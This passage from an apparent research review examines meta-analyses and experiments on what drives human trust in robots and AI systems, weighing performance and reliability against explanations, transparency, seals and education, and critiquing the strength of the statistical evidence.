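In meta-analyses of trust in robots, performance plays a much larger role. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) pooled ten papers that reported correlations and eleven that reported experiments. In all of them, people watched or interacted with a robot, in person or in a simulation.

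| Factor | Correlation with trust (r) | Effect on trust in experiments (d) |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's performance, such as how often it fails | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| The robot's other attributes, such as its looks or personality | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| The task, team and surroundings | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| The person | 0.09 | −0.02 |

The correlation of 0.34 between performance and trust corresponds to about 12% of the variation in trust, compared with the 4% that Atf and Lewis found for explainability. The two figures come from different studies of different machines, so the comparison is rough.

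The estimates for performance are also less solid than their fame suggests. The effect of 0.71 comes from two experiments, although these agreed closely (0.71 and 0.74). The correlation of 0.34 comes from five studies whose results varied far more than chance would explain. A 2026 review, *Human–Robot Interaction in Indoor Mobile Robotics*, still cites the 2011 analysis as the quantitative evidence that performance and other robot attributes matter most for trust.

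The analysis provides little evidence about education. Hancock and colleagues treated the amount of training a person has received as a factor relating to the person, and found hardly any studies of it. The figure of −0.02 comes from two studies with effects of +0.01 and −0.88, which could average −0.02 only if the first received nearly all the weight.

Hancock and colleagues updated the analysis in 2021 in *Evolving Trust in Robots* and found that factors in the person matter as well as factors in the robot and the setting. *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation*, which summarises the update, adds that the robot still mattered more than the person. The update counted satisfaction with the interaction as a personal factor, which is odd because people are usually more satisfied with a robot that works.

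Kaplan and colleagues, including Hancock, pooled 65 articles on trust in AI the same year. Hancock presented the results to the US National Academies in *Trust in AI* (2021). He said that reliability remained critical but called the rigorous research "threadbare". He also warned that designers could use the team's model to raise trust "even in malevolent systems".

*A meta-analysis of vulnerability and trust in human–robot interaction* recommends improving robots' performance where users are unsure how reliable the robot will be, but its statistics support this less firmly than they seem to. The researchers sorted studies by the kind of risk people faced. Their analysis of each kind separately was significant, but their comparison between the kinds was not. The results therefore suggest that some kinds of risk were linked to trust, but they don't clearly show that performance risk mattered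 more than the others.

A larger recent meta-analysis appears to favour transparency. Yu (2025), in *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*, combined 592 effect sizes from 104 articles and identified transparency as a critical source of trust. But Yu's definition of transparency includes how accurate the information is, along with how much the AI discloses about its reasoning, how clear the information is, and how well it fits the person. A program that gives more accurate information therefore counts as more transparent, so Yu attributes to transparency some of the effect on trust that Hancock and colleagues attribute to reliability.

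### Why the two kinds of study disagree

Unlike its users, people who only read about a system don't see its errors and know only what is in the description. Participants in Singapore had no way to find out that a company's AI was unreliable. *The Development of Overtrust* similarly distinguishes a robot's reputation, which people get from others, from its performance, which they see for themselves. Openness, seals and standards help people judge a system before they have any experience of it.

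Earlier experiments in which people learned how well a system had performed support this account. Outcomes changed trust in the robo-adviser more than a certificate or a proof did, and on the simulated military mission they changed trust more than explanations did. Once people had used the program that identified bacterial infestations, its reliability mattered more than its certificate.

Descriptions still matter, because many people never find out how reliable a system is. A refused loan applicant will not learn whether she would have repaid, and a job applicant will not learn whether the program chose the best candidate. Trust in such systems will continue to depend on what people hear about them and the institutions around them, however unreliable the systems are.

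Reliability can also create a false impression that another approach works. Suppose companies with accurate programs publish explanations, because they have little to hide, and companies with poor programs don't. Users rate the accurate programs 5.5 out of 7 for trust and the poor ones 4.5, purely because of the answers they get. A survey would find that people trust explained programs one point more, even if nobody had read an explanation. Companies with accurate programs may also be the first to apply for seals or train their customers. Randomised experiments avoid this problem.

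### Whether the effects add up

If each approach adds something, a government could combine them. Prissé and colleagues tested for combined effects by allowing the effect of one factor to depend on another. Compared with a company at the worst level of both, full explanations alone raised the grade by 1.77 and the best level of benevolence alone by 1.18. Together they raised it by more than the sum:

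1.77 + 1.18 + 0.40 = 3.35

Prissé and colleagues infer that people trust what a company says more when its actions support it. Participants may also have rated a company higher simply because it had no obvious flaw. The bonus of 0.40 is unlikely to be due to chance, though the researchers could have tested 40 such combinations, about two of which would seem significant by chance at the usual threshold. The significant combinations they report don't include full explanations with outside standards, the nearest thing in the study to transparency plus governance, so those two effects probably just add together.

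When people received more than a description, the results varied between experiments. On the military mission, a failure reduced trust by about as much whether or not the robot had explained itself, so explanation and success seem to have had separate, additive effects. In the British experiment by Wang and colleagues, a ChatGPT label lowered an article's perceived accuracy much less if people had first read an introduction to generative AI. Explanations may help only when people also get feedback, according to the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues, though the evidence for this is thin.

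No experiment seems to have given people an explanation, a lesson and a seal for the same system, separately and together, and then had them use it. One obstacle is that testing whether an explanation works better alongside a seal takes about four times as many participants as detecting an equally large effect of the explanation alone, because researchers have to compare two differences, each measured in only half of the sample. They would also need a reliable and an unreliable version of the system. Otherwise, they could find that combining all three approaches raises trust the most without learning whether it also makes people trust an unreliable system more.
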